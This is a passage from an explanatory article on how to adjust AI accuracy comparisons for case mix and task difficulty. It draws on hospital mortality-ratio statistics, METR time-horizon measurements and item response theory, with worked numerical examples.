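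The results of both methods also depend on how cases are divided into strata. Keiding and Clayton give the example of the Danish statistician Westergaard, who studied the deaths of doctors in 1882. Over several decades 341 had died, compared with 301 expected from the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. When Westergaard used separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392 and doctors looked healthier than average. An AI's ratio can cross 1 in the same way if "hard" covers cases of very different difficulty, so the next section discusses how to measure difficulty.

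### Why two ratios cannot safely be compared

Each ratio in the table validly compares one AI with the doctors. Comparing the ratios with each other is riskier, because each is based on a different set of cases.

The third AI shows how misleading this can be. If it receives 20 routine cases and 160 hard ones, it makes 49 errors, compared with 64.4 expected from the doctors, a ratio of 0.76. If it receives 170 routine cases and 10 hard ones, it makes 11.5 errors, compared with 7.4 expected, a ratio of 1.55. One clinic would conclude that the AI makes about a quarter fewer errors than its doctors, and another that it makes about 50% more. Both would be right about their own cases, but anyone who compared the two ratios in a league table would think the clinics were using different AIs.

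This is because the overall ratio is an average of the ratios within strata, weighted by each stratum's share of the expected errors. This AI makes 2.5 times as many errors as the doctors on routine cases (5% against 2%) and 0.75 times as many on hard ones (30% against 40%). Routine cases account for less than 1% of the expected errors in the first clinic, so the AI's weakness on them barely affects its overall ratio there. In the second clinic, they account for 46%.

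The problem disappears if the systems have the same case mix. It also disappears if each system's error rates are a constant multiple of the reference group's, so that if an AI's error rate is a third lower than the doctors' on hard cases, it is also a third lower on routine ones. There is no particular reason to expect a constant multiple from an AI, because the cases that are hard for people are only partly the same as those that are hard for it.

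Statisticians have known about this for a long time. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, quote a 1934 warning by the statistician Yule that indirect standardisation "is only safe for the comparison of single pairs of populations". They went on to test the ratio against five requirements that they thought any fair measure of hospital mortality should meet:

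- If deaths rise in any group of patients that a hospital treats, its score gets worse.
- The score does not depend on the hospital's case mix.
- The score does not depend on the hospital's size.
- Two hospitals with the same death rate in every group get the same score.
- A hospital that is at least as good as another in every group, and better in one, gets the better score.

If the expected death rates come from outside the hospitals being compared, the ratio meets only the first and third requirements. Its failure on the last one is perhaps the most surprising, and is easy to reproduce with the clinic's figures. Suppose a fourth AI is right on 98.8% of routine cases and 69% of hard ones, slightly worse than the first AI on both. If it receives 170 routine cases and 10 hard ones, its ratio is 0.69. The first AI has a ratio of 0.75 on its usual cases, so it ranks behind the fourth despite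 being more accurate on both kinds of case.

The expected rates often come from pooling the same hospitals that are being compared, and the ratio then meets none of the five requirements. A hospital that treats most of the patients of some kind largely sets the standard for that kind. Roessler and colleagues show that more deaths among those patients can then lower the hospital's ratio. This happens when the ratio multiplied by the hospital's share of all such patients is greater than 1, as it is for a hospital with a ratio of 1.5 that treats 80% of the patients with a rare condition. The same could happen with an AI that handled most of the cases in some specialism and helped to set its own benchmark. Roessler and colleagues recommend using an outside reference where there is one.

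These proofs show what can happen, and Roessler and colleagues illustrate them with invented hospitals. In *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) tested how much the problem matters in real hospitals. They started with the 2009 ratios of 61 Dutch hospitals, 15 of which were significantly better than expected and seven significantly worse. They then changed each hospital's case mix on paper but kept its actual and expected death rates within each group of patients the same. A measure of quality should not move when only the case mix changes.

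In the first test, the researchers gave every hospital the average split between urgent and planned admissions. The ratios moved by 0.72 points on average, and no hospital changed category. In another test, they gave every hospital the average mix of patients by comorbidity, meaning the other illnesses that patients had. Most hospitals again moved little, but eight changed category, and one hospital's ratio rose from 95 to 123, which moved it from 23rd place to 57th. The researchers also gave each hospital the comorbidity mix of every other hospital in turn. For 35 of the 61 hospitals, at least one of those mixes would have changed the hospital's category.

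Dutch general hospitals have fairly similar patients, so the average mix was usually fairly close to a hospital's own. The mix of cases may vary much more between AI systems. Urgent admissions ranged from 38% to 76% of the total at the Dutch hospitals, while the share of hard cases in the examples above ranges from 6% to 89%. Pouw and colleagues suggest comparing hospitals only with others of a similar type, and a buyer could likewise compare ratios only among AIs that receive roughly the same cases.

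Many health systems publish the ratio anyway. *Models and methods for analysing clustered recurrent hospitalisations* points out that direct standardisation can seem less relevant to the people running a facility, because it measures their performance on a mix of patients they do not treat. A more practical obstacle is that direct standardisation often cannot be calculated.

### When a system has never seen some kinds of case

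Direct standardisation uses each system's accuracy in every stratum, so each system must have handled some cases in all of them. This condition is called *overlap*.

Suppose the clinic's doctors had sent the AI only hard cases and it had got 70% of them right. Its accuracy on routine cases, which make up 80% of the full mix, would then be unknown. Its standardised accuracy would be 14% if it were wrong on all the routine cases and 94% if it were right on all of them. Sending it more hard cases would not narrow this range. The data could not show that a system that gets 70% of hard cases right would also do well on easy ones, and AI systems sometimes fail on things that people find simple.

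Having only a few cases in a stratum is nearly as bad. If the clinic's AI got all 20 of its routine cases right, an analyst still could not rule out a 14% error rate on routine cases at the usual level of confidence. An error rate that high would lower the AI's accuracy on the full mix by 11 percentage points and put it well behind the doctors.

Indirect standardisation avoids the difficulty because a stratum in which the AI has no cases adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the ratio. Only the reference group needs to have handled every kind of case that the AI received. *Classification and estimation of case-mix adjusted performance indices for binary outcomes* (Doretti and Montanari, 2024) gives an example from 47 nursing homes in Umbria, Italy, where the regional government sorts residents into 30 groups by the care they need. The homes had 1,748 residents, but only 46% of the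 1,410 combinations of home and group contained anyone, so direct standardisation was impossible. The indirect ratio can be calculated for every home, but it doesn't measure how a home would treat kinds of residents it has never had.

More data does not necessarily help. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) used about 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals. Its model grouped patients by diagnosis, age, sex, type of admission and other illnesses, which produced over 5,000 combinations. Every hospital had some combinations with no patients. At many hospitals, the combinations that did have patients accounted for less than 80% of the national caseload.

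If an analyst skips the empty combinations, the results can be absurd. Nicholl and colleagues imagine two hospitals, one of which does not admit children. Its death rates for adults and elderly people are 20% higher than the other hospital's. Yet if the analyst adds nothing for children, its standardised death rate is 12%, compared with 15% for the other hospital, only because its total leaves out a quarter of the patients.

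The usual correction is to scale up the remaining weights so that they add to 1. This raises the hospital's rate to 16%, making it 7% worse than the other hospital instead of 20% worse. The correction is incomplete because the missing children were at higher risk than the average patient, and only one hospital's figure includes them. For an AI that had seen only hard cases, rescaling would just give its raw accuracy.

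Nicholl and colleagues propose grouping patients by their overall risk instead. They fit a statistical model to data from all the hospitals, use it to predict each patient's chance of dying, and sort patients into 10 to 20 bands of predicted risk. They then apply direct standardisation to the bands. An elderly patient in for planned surgery and a younger emergency patient may fall in the same band, so a hospital needs some patients at each level of risk but not of every type. In the English data, two of the eight hospitals with the worst scores under ordinary direct standardisation, with rescaled weights, were not among the worst 40 under the new method. The new scores were very close to the indirectly standardised ratios, so using the ratio may do little harm when hospitals have similar patients.

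The method assumes that everyone in a band has about the same risk. With enough bands this seems reasonable for hospitals, and the results barely changed between 10 bands and 25. The assumption is stronger when comparing people with an AI. Two cases that doctors get wrong equally often may fall in the same band even though the AI always gets one right and the other wrong. Banding also can't help if the AI has no cases in the easiest bands.

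### Regression and weighting

With many features to adjust for, analysts usually turn to a model. A common choice is logistic regression, in which the log odds that system *k* is right on a case are the sum of two parts:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β* · *x* + *ψ*ₖ

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer, *x* lists the case's features, *β* gives the effect of each feature, and *ψ*ₖ is the effect of system *k*. Once the analyst has estimated *β* and *ψ*ₖ from the data, the model can predict the chance that system *k* would answer any case correctly, including cases it never received. Averaging these predictions over the full caseload gives the system's directly standardised accuracy.

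In this form the model assumes that a feature makes a case harder by the same amount for every system. It can therefore produce an estimate even without overlap, by using other systems' results to fill any gap. Suppose the third AI, which is right on 95% of routine cases and 70% of hard ones, has received only hard cases. On those, its odds of being right are about 1.56 times the doctors' odds. The model assumes the same advantage on routine cases, where the doctors are right 98% of the time, and predicts that the AI would be right 98.7% of the time. The AI's estimated accuracy on the full mix is then 93.0%, above the doctors' 90.4%, but its true accuracy is 90.0%, slightly below theirs.

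The model's output would not reveal the mistake. Varewyck, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2014), in *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance*, warn that the standard errors from such a model may not reflect the extrapolation, so that "the user is left without warning". An analyst can let the effect of difficulty differ between systems, but only if each system has enough of both easy and hard cases to estimate it.

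Weighting uses the cases the AI received to represent those it did not. The analyst weights each received case by 1 divided by its *escalation probability*, the chance that a case with its features is sent to the AI. In the clinic, 20 of the 800 routine cases reach the AI, so the probability is 2.5% and each counts as 40 cases. Of the 200 hard cases, 160 reach it, so each counts as 1.25. The AI's 19.8 right answers on routine cases then count as 792 and its 112 on hard cases as 140, for a total of 932 out of 1,000. This matches the earlier 93.2% because, with simple strata, weighting and direct standardisation are the same calculation.

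Weighting is especially useful when there are too many features to stratify on, because a model can estimate the probability of escalation from all of them at once. Weighting makes no assumption about how features affect accuracy, but the escalation model has to be right. Every case must also have some chance of reaching the AI, which is another form of the overlap condition. When that chance is small, the weights become very large and a few cases can determine the result.

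Some weighting methods make a lack of overlap visible. The one that Zubizarreta and colleagues favour searches for positive weights on a practice's own patients that make their average characteristics match the target, and it gives no estimate if no such weights exist. Of the 600 cancer practices, 294 had no patients of at least one relevant type, such as Black patients or those with ovarian cancer, and could not be matched to the average American patient this way. A regression would have produced an estimate for all 600. In simulations, the stricter method had the smallest errors wherever it gave an estimate. Where it gives none, the researchers suggest weighting for as many characteristics as possible and using regression only for the rest.

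Regression and weighting can also be combined so that each covers for the other. For *N* cases, let *m*(*x*) be the regression's prediction of the AI's chance of being right and *e*(*x*) the escalation probability. *R* is 1 if the AI received the case and 0 if not, and *S* is 1 if it was right and 0 if wrong. The *doubly robust* estimate of its accuracy on all cases is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ [ *m*(*x*ᵢ) + (*R*ᵢ / *e*(*x*ᵢ)) × (*S*ᵢ − *m*(*x*ᵢ)) ]

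The first term is the regression's prediction for every case. The second corrects it using the cases where we can see how far off the prediction was. Suppose the third AI had received 20 routine cases and answered 19 correctly, while a poor regression still predicted 98.7%. The regression would then predict 19.74 correct answers, which is 0.74 too many. Each case counts as 40, so the overestimate is about 30 in 1,000 cases, or 3 points. Subtracting this from 93.0% gives the correct 90.0%. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the regression or the model of escalation is right.

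*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) applies this to AI systems that decline to answer some cases. The aim is to estimate how accurate such a system would be if it had to answer every case, which matters if, for instance, a car's software hands control to a driver who is not paying attention. In a simulation with two systems, one was 86% accurate both across all cases and on those it chose to answer. The other was 74% accurate across all cases but 81% accurate on those it answered, because it was more likely to decline cases it would have got wrong.

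The researchers then generated 2,000 cases at a time and estimated the gap between the two systems, with a 95% confidence interval that should miss the true gap 5% of the time. The doubly robust interval missed at that rate when it used flexible machine-learning models. The intervals from regression alone missed between 64% and 91% of the time. Weighting alone could be reliable, but its intervals were about twice as wide. When the researchers used simple linear models for both parts, the doubly robust interval missed every time. The method needs at least one of its two models to be right, and neither linear model could describe a system that declined cases near its decision boundary.

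Adjusting for case mix is in one respect easier when an AI chooses its own cases than when a doctor chooses them. The AI can decline a case only on the basis of its inputs, so if the evaluator has the same inputs, no hidden factor can link the choice to the right answer. A doctor, however, may have seen something that is not in the data. Every method in this section assumes that the doctor's choice did not depend on such information, or that the information has no bearing on a case's difficulty. A later section considers what to do when this assumption fails.

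Overlap, though, is often worse when the AI chooses which cases to answer. Many systems decline every case when their confidence is below a fixed threshold, so some kinds of case are never answered. Choe and colleagues point out that the system could then be arbitrarily bad on the cases it declines, and no statistical method would detect it. They suggest that auditors require vendors to supply a version that answers at least a small random share of every kind of case.

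### Small numbers

If a hospital department has used an AI system 20 times and the system was right 12 times, its observed accuracy is 60%, but a system whose true accuracy is 80% could get the same result by chance. In a ranking of many systems, those with the fewest cases tend to take the top and bottom places.

*Shrinkage* deals with this by pulling each system's figure towards the average for all of them, and pulling harder when there are fewer cases. In a simple version, the adjusted figure for a system with *n* cases is

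[*n* / (*n* + *k*)] × own accuracy + [*k* / (*n* + *k*)] × average accuracy

The constant *k* depends on how much the systems' true accuracies differ. If the average accuracy is 80% and the true accuracies typically lie within about 9 points of it, *k* is about 20. The AI that was right on 12 cases out of 20 then gets an adjusted figure of 70%. If it had been right on 300 out of 500, its adjusted figure would be 60.8%, because 500 cases are enough evidence to leave its raw 60% almost unchanged.

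Statisticians usually build shrinkage into the regression by assuming that the system effects *ψ*ₖ come from a normal distribution. *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in German hospitals, notes that shrunken figures predict a hospital's future performance better than unshrunken ones. This is useful to anyone choosing a hospital, since published results are always somewhat out of date. Shrinkage also protects small hospitals from being labelled bad by chance.

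Shrinkage makes bad small hospitals hard to find. Varewyck and colleagues simulated 63 Belgian centres that treated colorectal cancer, with 2,355 patients in total, and counted how often each method identified the high-risk centres. A standard model with shrinkage found 29% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable centres. A model that estimated each centre's effect separately, with a correction to keep it stable for small centres, found 62% but wrongly flagged 9%. The two models classified about the same share of centres correctly overall, because the shrinkage model classified nearly all centres as acceptable. The doubly robust method found 54% and wrongly flagged 12%, and the researchers did not recommend it for routine use in that form.

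Shrinkage assumes that, before seeing the results, we have no reason to think one system is better than another. That is doubtful for hospitals, since small ones may have less experience with an operation. It is more doubtful for AI, where each version tends to improve on the last. A new model with 20 cases would at first get an estimate close to the average of its predecessors, even if it were much better than any of them. An analyst can reduce the problem by shrinking towards the average of comparable systems, such as recent models, but must then decide which systems are comparable.

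### Watching observed and expected figures over time

A ratio can rise because observed errors went up or because expected errors went down, and these call for different responses. In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, Mohammed and Stevens (2013) studied Shropshire and Telford, an English hospital trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year, enough to label it a high-mortality trust. Most of the rise came from one of its two hospitals, the Princess Royal, whose ratio went from 105 to 130.

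Mohammed and Stevens plotted each month's observed and expected deaths separately. Observed deaths had been fairly stable at both hospitals, but the number of deaths the model predicted had fallen. At the Princess Royal, expected deaths stayed below their three-year average for ten months in a row.

The patients may have been less ill, in which case a stable number of deaths would be bad news, or the hospital may have been recording their illnesses less fully, which would make the model underestimate their risk. The patients' average age and the share who were emergencies had hardly changed, and they were staying in hospital longer, which does not suggest a healthier group. But staff were recording fewer diagnoses per patient. The researchers concluded that incomplete records explained at least part of the rise, though they couldn't say how much. The trust's own review of case notes found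 no significant concerns about care. Record-keeping does not explain everything, however, because expected deaths at the other hospital also fell for a time while staff there were recording more diagnoses.

An AI's ratio is just as sensitive to how people label its cases. Suppose the clinic's staff get busy and log half of the AI's 160 hard cases as routine. If the expected error rates stay the same, the expected number of errors drops from 64.4 to 34. The AI still makes 48.2 errors, so its ratio rises from 0.75 to 1.42 even though its answers are the same. Staff could also mislabel cases on purpose, and some hospitals have had reason to. A plot of observed and expected errors would at least show which of the two had changed.

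To judge whether a movement is more than chance, many hospitals use *control charts*. A chart shows a figure month by month, with a central line at its average and limits on either side. For a proportion with average *p* and *n* cases a month, the limits are roughly

*p* ± 3 √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

Points that scatter between the limits count as *common-cause variation*, the normal fluctuation of a stable process. A point outside the limits, or a long run of points on one side of the center line, suggests *special-cause variation*, and someone should look for the reason. The clinic's AI averages 73.2% with 180 cases a month, so its limits are about 63% and 83%.

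In the previous section's example, the AI got worse at hard cases, but an easier case mix raised its raw accuracy to 78.6%. A chart of raw accuracy would miss the decline because the figure rose and stayed inside the chart's limits. A *risk-adjusted* chart compares each month's results with what the AI's earlier accuracy would predict for that month's cases. It would show about 236 right answers out of 300, where 245 were expected. One such month could be chance, but five in a row below the expected number would be a signal of decline.

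Marshall and Mohammed (2007), in *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates*, compared raw and adjusted charts for heart bypass surgery in New York between 1994 and 2003. Adjustment mattered a lot when they compared hospitals within a year, since only four of the ten signals in the adjusted charts also appeared in the raw ones. When they compared each hospital with its own past, the raw charts caught 10 of 16 signals and gave few false alarms. They suggest that a hospital may not need adjustment to monitor itself, because its case mix rarely changes much from year to year. A clinic could not rely on this for an AI, because the AI's case mix may change within weeks as doctors learn when to consult it.

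## Measuring how hard a case is

The adjustments in the previous section all require someone to sort the cases into routine and hard. If the sorting is poor, the adjusted accuracy can be further from the truth than the raw accuracy.

A measure of difficulty should be fixed before the AI answers. Someone other than the party being assessed should record it, and it should mean the same thing wherever people use it.

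If a case's difficulty is not measured before the AI answers, the answer can affect the measurement. Suppose a clinic counted a case as hard whenever the doctor asked the AI a second time. Wrong answers often prompt a second question, so the AI's mistakes would make its cases look harder and raise its adjusted score.

*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* (Van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner, 2011) examined 418,566 admissions to six Dutch hospitals over five years, grouping patients by how often they were admitted. Deaths were 27% above the standard model's prediction among patients admitted once, and 65% below it among those admitted more than 20 times. The researchers concluded that the model may make hospitals with many returning patients look better than they are.

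But much of this pattern arises because patients who die cannot be admitted again, so anyone with more than 20 admissions must have survived the first 20. The researchers also grouped admissions by whether each was the patient's first, second, third and so on, which a hospital can know on the day the patient arrives. The mortality ratios for these groups were all between 90 and 99.

An independent record matters because whoever is being assessed benefits from calling their cases hard. Later sections describe hospitals and AI developers deliberately relabelling cases, but honest people can also overstate difficulty without meaning to. A doctor who has just seen the AI get a case wrong may well remember the case as hard.

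### The constant risk fallacy

The easiest requirement to overlook is that a measure must mean the same thing everywhere. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores* (Mohammed, Rudge and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two identical patients who are unconscious after a stroke. One is diagnosed with stroke and the other with syncope (fainting). A model that adjusts for diagnosis will predict that the second patient survives. If both die, the hospital that recorded "syncope" looks worse.

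Nicholl, one of the researchers behind direct risk standardisation, named this problem the *constant risk fallacy*, the assumption that a recorded factor carries the same risk in every group. The assumption is most likely to fail when the factor is only a stand-in for the real risk, as "emergency admission" is for being very ill. If one hospital admits people as emergencies only when their lives are in danger, and another does so whenever a family doctor wants a quick opinion, the label carries a higher risk at the first hospital.

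Adjusting for case mix can add bias. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four ways of adjusting for case mix in non-randomised studies, and none adequately removed the bias. On average, the unadjusted results agreed better with those of randomised trials than the adjusted results did.

There is some evidence that this affects English mortality ratios. In 2009 Mohammed and others examined whether the factors in the standard model carried the same risk in different hospitals. According to van den Bosch and colleagues' summary, the effects of comorbidity and admission type varied considerably between hospitals, possibly because hospitals coded illnesses and admitted patients differently. In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) replied for the university unit that had developed the model. They list the mechanisms that the critics proposed, including differential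 measurement error, where some hospitals record a factor more accurately than others. Incomplete records of this kind explained part of the rise in Shropshire and Telford's ratio.

Varying effects do not prove that the labels are at fault, however. A hospital that was unusually bad at treating emergencies would produce the same pattern, and the adjusted figures would then reflect a real difference in care.

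The same problem can arise with an AI. Suppose an insurer has two offices that use the same AI to assess claims. Each office sends it 100 simple claims and 100 difficult ones. It is right on 90% of the simple claims and 60% of the difficult ones, so its raw accuracy is 75% in both offices. The insurer knows only which claims staff escalated as complex, not which were really difficult. Staff in the first office escalate half of the difficult claims. Staff in the second escalate all the difficult claims and half of the simple ones.

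| | Escalated as complex | AI's accuracy on these | Other claims | AI's accuracy on these | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 50 | 60% | 150 | 80% | 75% | 70% |
| Second office | 150 | 70% | 50 | 90% | 75% | 80% |

The adjusted figures apply each office's results to the two offices' combined mix, which is half complex. This makes the same AI look 10 points better in the second office, although the claims there are just as hard and the raw figures were correct.

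Statisticians advise checking whether a factor has the same effect in every group before adjusting for it. Here that check would not reveal a problem, because the AI's accuracy is 20 points lower on complex claims in both offices. A better check would be to have one person label a sample of claims from both offices without knowing which office each came from. That person would find about as many complex claims in each office, whereas staff had found three times as many in the second office as in the first.

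### Ways to measure difficulty

The safest measures are often features of the case that require no interpretation. Mohammed and colleagues predicted deaths among 23,248 emergency admissions to a large English hospital from patients' ages, vital signs and routine blood tests, all recorded within a day of admission. Their model sorted patients into 17 groups with death rates from 0.2% to 60%. Among patients held back for testing, about 85% of the time it ranked a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived.

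Blood tests meet the requirements better than diagnostic codes, which hospitals assign after the patient has left. Staff order the tests to treat the patient, laboratories check their quality, and two identical patients should get the same results in any hospital. But about 30% of emergency admissions lacked a full set of measurements, and the researchers suspected that some of those patients were too well to need the tests and others too sick to have them.

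For an AI, comparable features might be the length of a document, the resolution of a scan or the number of drugs a patient takes. These are easy to record and hard to dispute, but they may have little to do with why the AI makes mistakes.

Another way to measure difficulty is by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. This is easy to understand and puts very different tasks on one scale. But it is expensive to measure, it depends on who does the work, and a long task can be tedious rather than hard.

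Disagreement among experts can often be measured without extra work, as when two readers already examine every mammogram. It identifies ambiguous cases well, but experts can also agree and be wrong. Careless readers also disagree more often. If two readers each make independent errors on 2% of yes-or-no judgements, they will disagree on about 4% of cases. If they each err on 10%, they will disagree on 18%. A department with worse readers would therefore appear to have harder cases.

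An analyst could get a finer scale by showing each case to a panel of 20 doctors and counting how many get it right. This requires a known right answer and a lot of doctors' time, and the result is still rough. If 14 of the 20 are right, the share of all such doctors who would be right could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The panel should not include the doctors the analyst is comparing with the AI, because some cases would then be rated hard partly because those doctors happened to get them wrong.

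Asking another AI model to rate each case is much cheaper, and one model can apply the same standard to every office. But a model may misrate how hard cases are. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, point out that models often can't accurately estimate their own abilities, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to difficulty. If the rating model has the same blind spots as the AI being assessed, it will rate some of the cases that both get wrong as easy.

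The researchers based their own measure of difficulty on other AI systems' results. A question that most models get wrong is hard for models, even if people expected it to be easy. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, which the next section explains, and then tested the estimates on models from the Qwen3 family, whose results they had not used. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

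This method requires many systems to have answered the same questions, which is common for public tests but rare for a clinic's cases. A clinic could instead run several older models on its stored cases. It would have to repeat this from time to time, because different cases may be difficult for newer models.

### Whether cases that are hard for people are hard for AI

Kordi and colleagues also compared their estimates with human measures of difficulty, using six sets of test questions and the results of more than 4,000 models on each. The human measures included a question's intended school grade, experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard, the number of steps in the solution, and the length of the question and answer. They calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the questions matched the ranking from the models' results. A correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no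 relation.

Most of the correlations with difficulty for models were weak. The highest was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, followed by 0.49, for the number of steps on a set of primary-school mathematics problems. Neither measure worked consistently. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 on the competition problems, and answer length had a correlation of −0.28 on a set of exam questions from many subjects.

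Despite this, human difficulty may still be useful for judging AI. None of these measures counts how often people actually get a question wrong, and a long answer is not always a hard one. Questions within one test also tend to be similarly difficult, which weakens any correlation. A clinic's cases may range from a common cold to a rare cancer, and over such a range human and AI difficulty could correlate much more strongly.

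A case can also be harder for one AI than for another. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 questions from a reasoning test. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, were only seven correct answers apart, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in the right order and Smaug was better at a type of logic puzzle. No single ranking of those questions by difficulty would be right for both models.

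To describe such differences, the researchers placed models and questions on a two-dimensional map. The log odds that model *m* is right on question *i* are

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *θ*ₘ + *β*ᵢ − ‖*z*ₘ − *w*ᵢ‖

Here *θ*ₘ is the model's general ability and *β*ᵢ is how easy the question is. The last term is the distance between the model's position *z*ₘ and the question's position *w*ᵢ. Because of this term, a weaker model can have a better chance than a stronger one on questions near its own position, which would be impossible if the chance depended only on ability and easiness.

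Many of the questions that were close together on the map had the same correct answer. In a task about following directions, the questions formed two groups, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Two versions of the model Mistral 7B scored almost the same on a task about humorous changes to names, but one did about 30 points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

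These leanings had a large effect on the rankings. For two models whose totals were 14 answers apart, removing the estimated effect of the leanings moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions. The grouping by correct answer was stronger when evaluators scored the models on an option's letter than when they scored them on its text. Some of the differences between models therefore come from the test format and may not matter for an AI that writes its advice in full.

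Adjusting an AI's results for how hard humans find the cases can make a comparison worse if human difficulty ratings don't predict the AI's errors. Suppose an AI reads patients' notes and is right on 95% of typed cases and 70% of handwritten ones, however hard doctors find them. One clinic sends it 20 cases that doctors call routine and 160 they call hard, and 10% of each group are handwritten. A second clinic sends it 160 routine cases and 20 hard ones, and half of each group are handwritten. On average, the AI would make 13.5 errors on the first clinic's cases and 31.5 on the second's.

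Direct standardisation by the doctors' labels leaves the AI's accuracy unchanged at 92.5% in the first clinic and 82.5% in the second, because within each clinic the AI is equally accurate on routine and hard cases. A reader would assume that the analyst had accounted for difficulty and that the remaining 10-point gap reflected the AI's performance, but handwriting causes the whole gap.

Indirect standardisation is worse. If the doctors err on 2% of routine cases and 40% of hard ones, we would expect them to make 64.4 errors on the first clinic's cases and 11.2 on the second's. The AI's ratios of actual to expected errors are then 0.21 and 2.81. The second ratio is 13 times the first, although the AI made only 2.3 times as many errors at the second clinic.

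A simple comparison of the AI's accuracy in the strata that people call easy and hard would have exposed the problem. If its accuracy is no lower in the hard stratum, the strata do not measure difficulty for that AI.

### METR's human-time scale

METR measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a skilled person, and on METR's tasks this measure does predict AI errors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the task length, in skilled-human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The AI usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person.

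To find the length of a task, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. A task must be a single piece of work that is hard to split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This removes one objection to measuring difficulty by time, that long tasks may only be repetitive.

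In METR's standard model, the chance that an AI succeeds on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

where *h* is the AI's time horizon and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, the AI would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, they added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some AI abilities were still improving exponentially. METR had previously warned that its older tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

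The update also covered work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time a person needs for a task is therefore not a sufficient measure of how hard it is for an AI. Difficulty also depends on whether a program can check the answer, partly because developers can train models more easily on tasks where one can.

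Even on software tasks, the relation between human time and difficulty for AI is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks. METR's model assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. When they estimated the shape of the curve from the data instead, human time predicted difficulty well overall, but difficulty barely rose between two and 30 minutes. Extending a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An analyst would also gain very little by putting five-minute and 20-minute tasks in separate strata.

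The time a task takes people is also a better measure of difficulty for groups of tasks than for single tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are uncertain. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Measurements are scarcest for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a March research note, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of times from single attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

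Random errors of this kind inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too high. According to the March note, correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though the effect could be anywhere from no change to a 60% reduction.

Another error works in the opposite direction, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Selection therefore also affects the people who set the scale. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

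The estimated rate of progress is more reliable than the estimated horizons. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times were too short by the same factor, every horizon would be too short by that factor, but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether it had.

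METR also warns against treating its task times as the time ordinary work would take. The people it times are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so an employee who knows the code would probably be faster. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and mostly concern software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's studies, AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole.

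Figures from inside AI companies suggest that this matters a great deal. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work with estimates for the same models on METR's scale. At an 80% success rate, the METR-scale estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These estimates were extrapolated from another index of AI ability, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. On Anthropic's chat site, the horizon was longer than the METR-scale estimate, partly because users chose which tasks to bring.

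The label "two-hour task" is therefore subject to the constant risk fallacy, just as "emergency admission" is. A company that wants to sort its cases by human time would have to time some of them itself and check that its AI fails more often on the longer ones.

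## Comparing systems that answered different questions

METR timed people on its tasks and used the times to measure difficulty. Without such a measurement, an analyst can estimate difficulty from the systems' own results, as long as the systems have some questions in common. The same calculation can rank two systems that never answered the same question, if other systems link them by sharing questions with both.

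### Linking through shared questions

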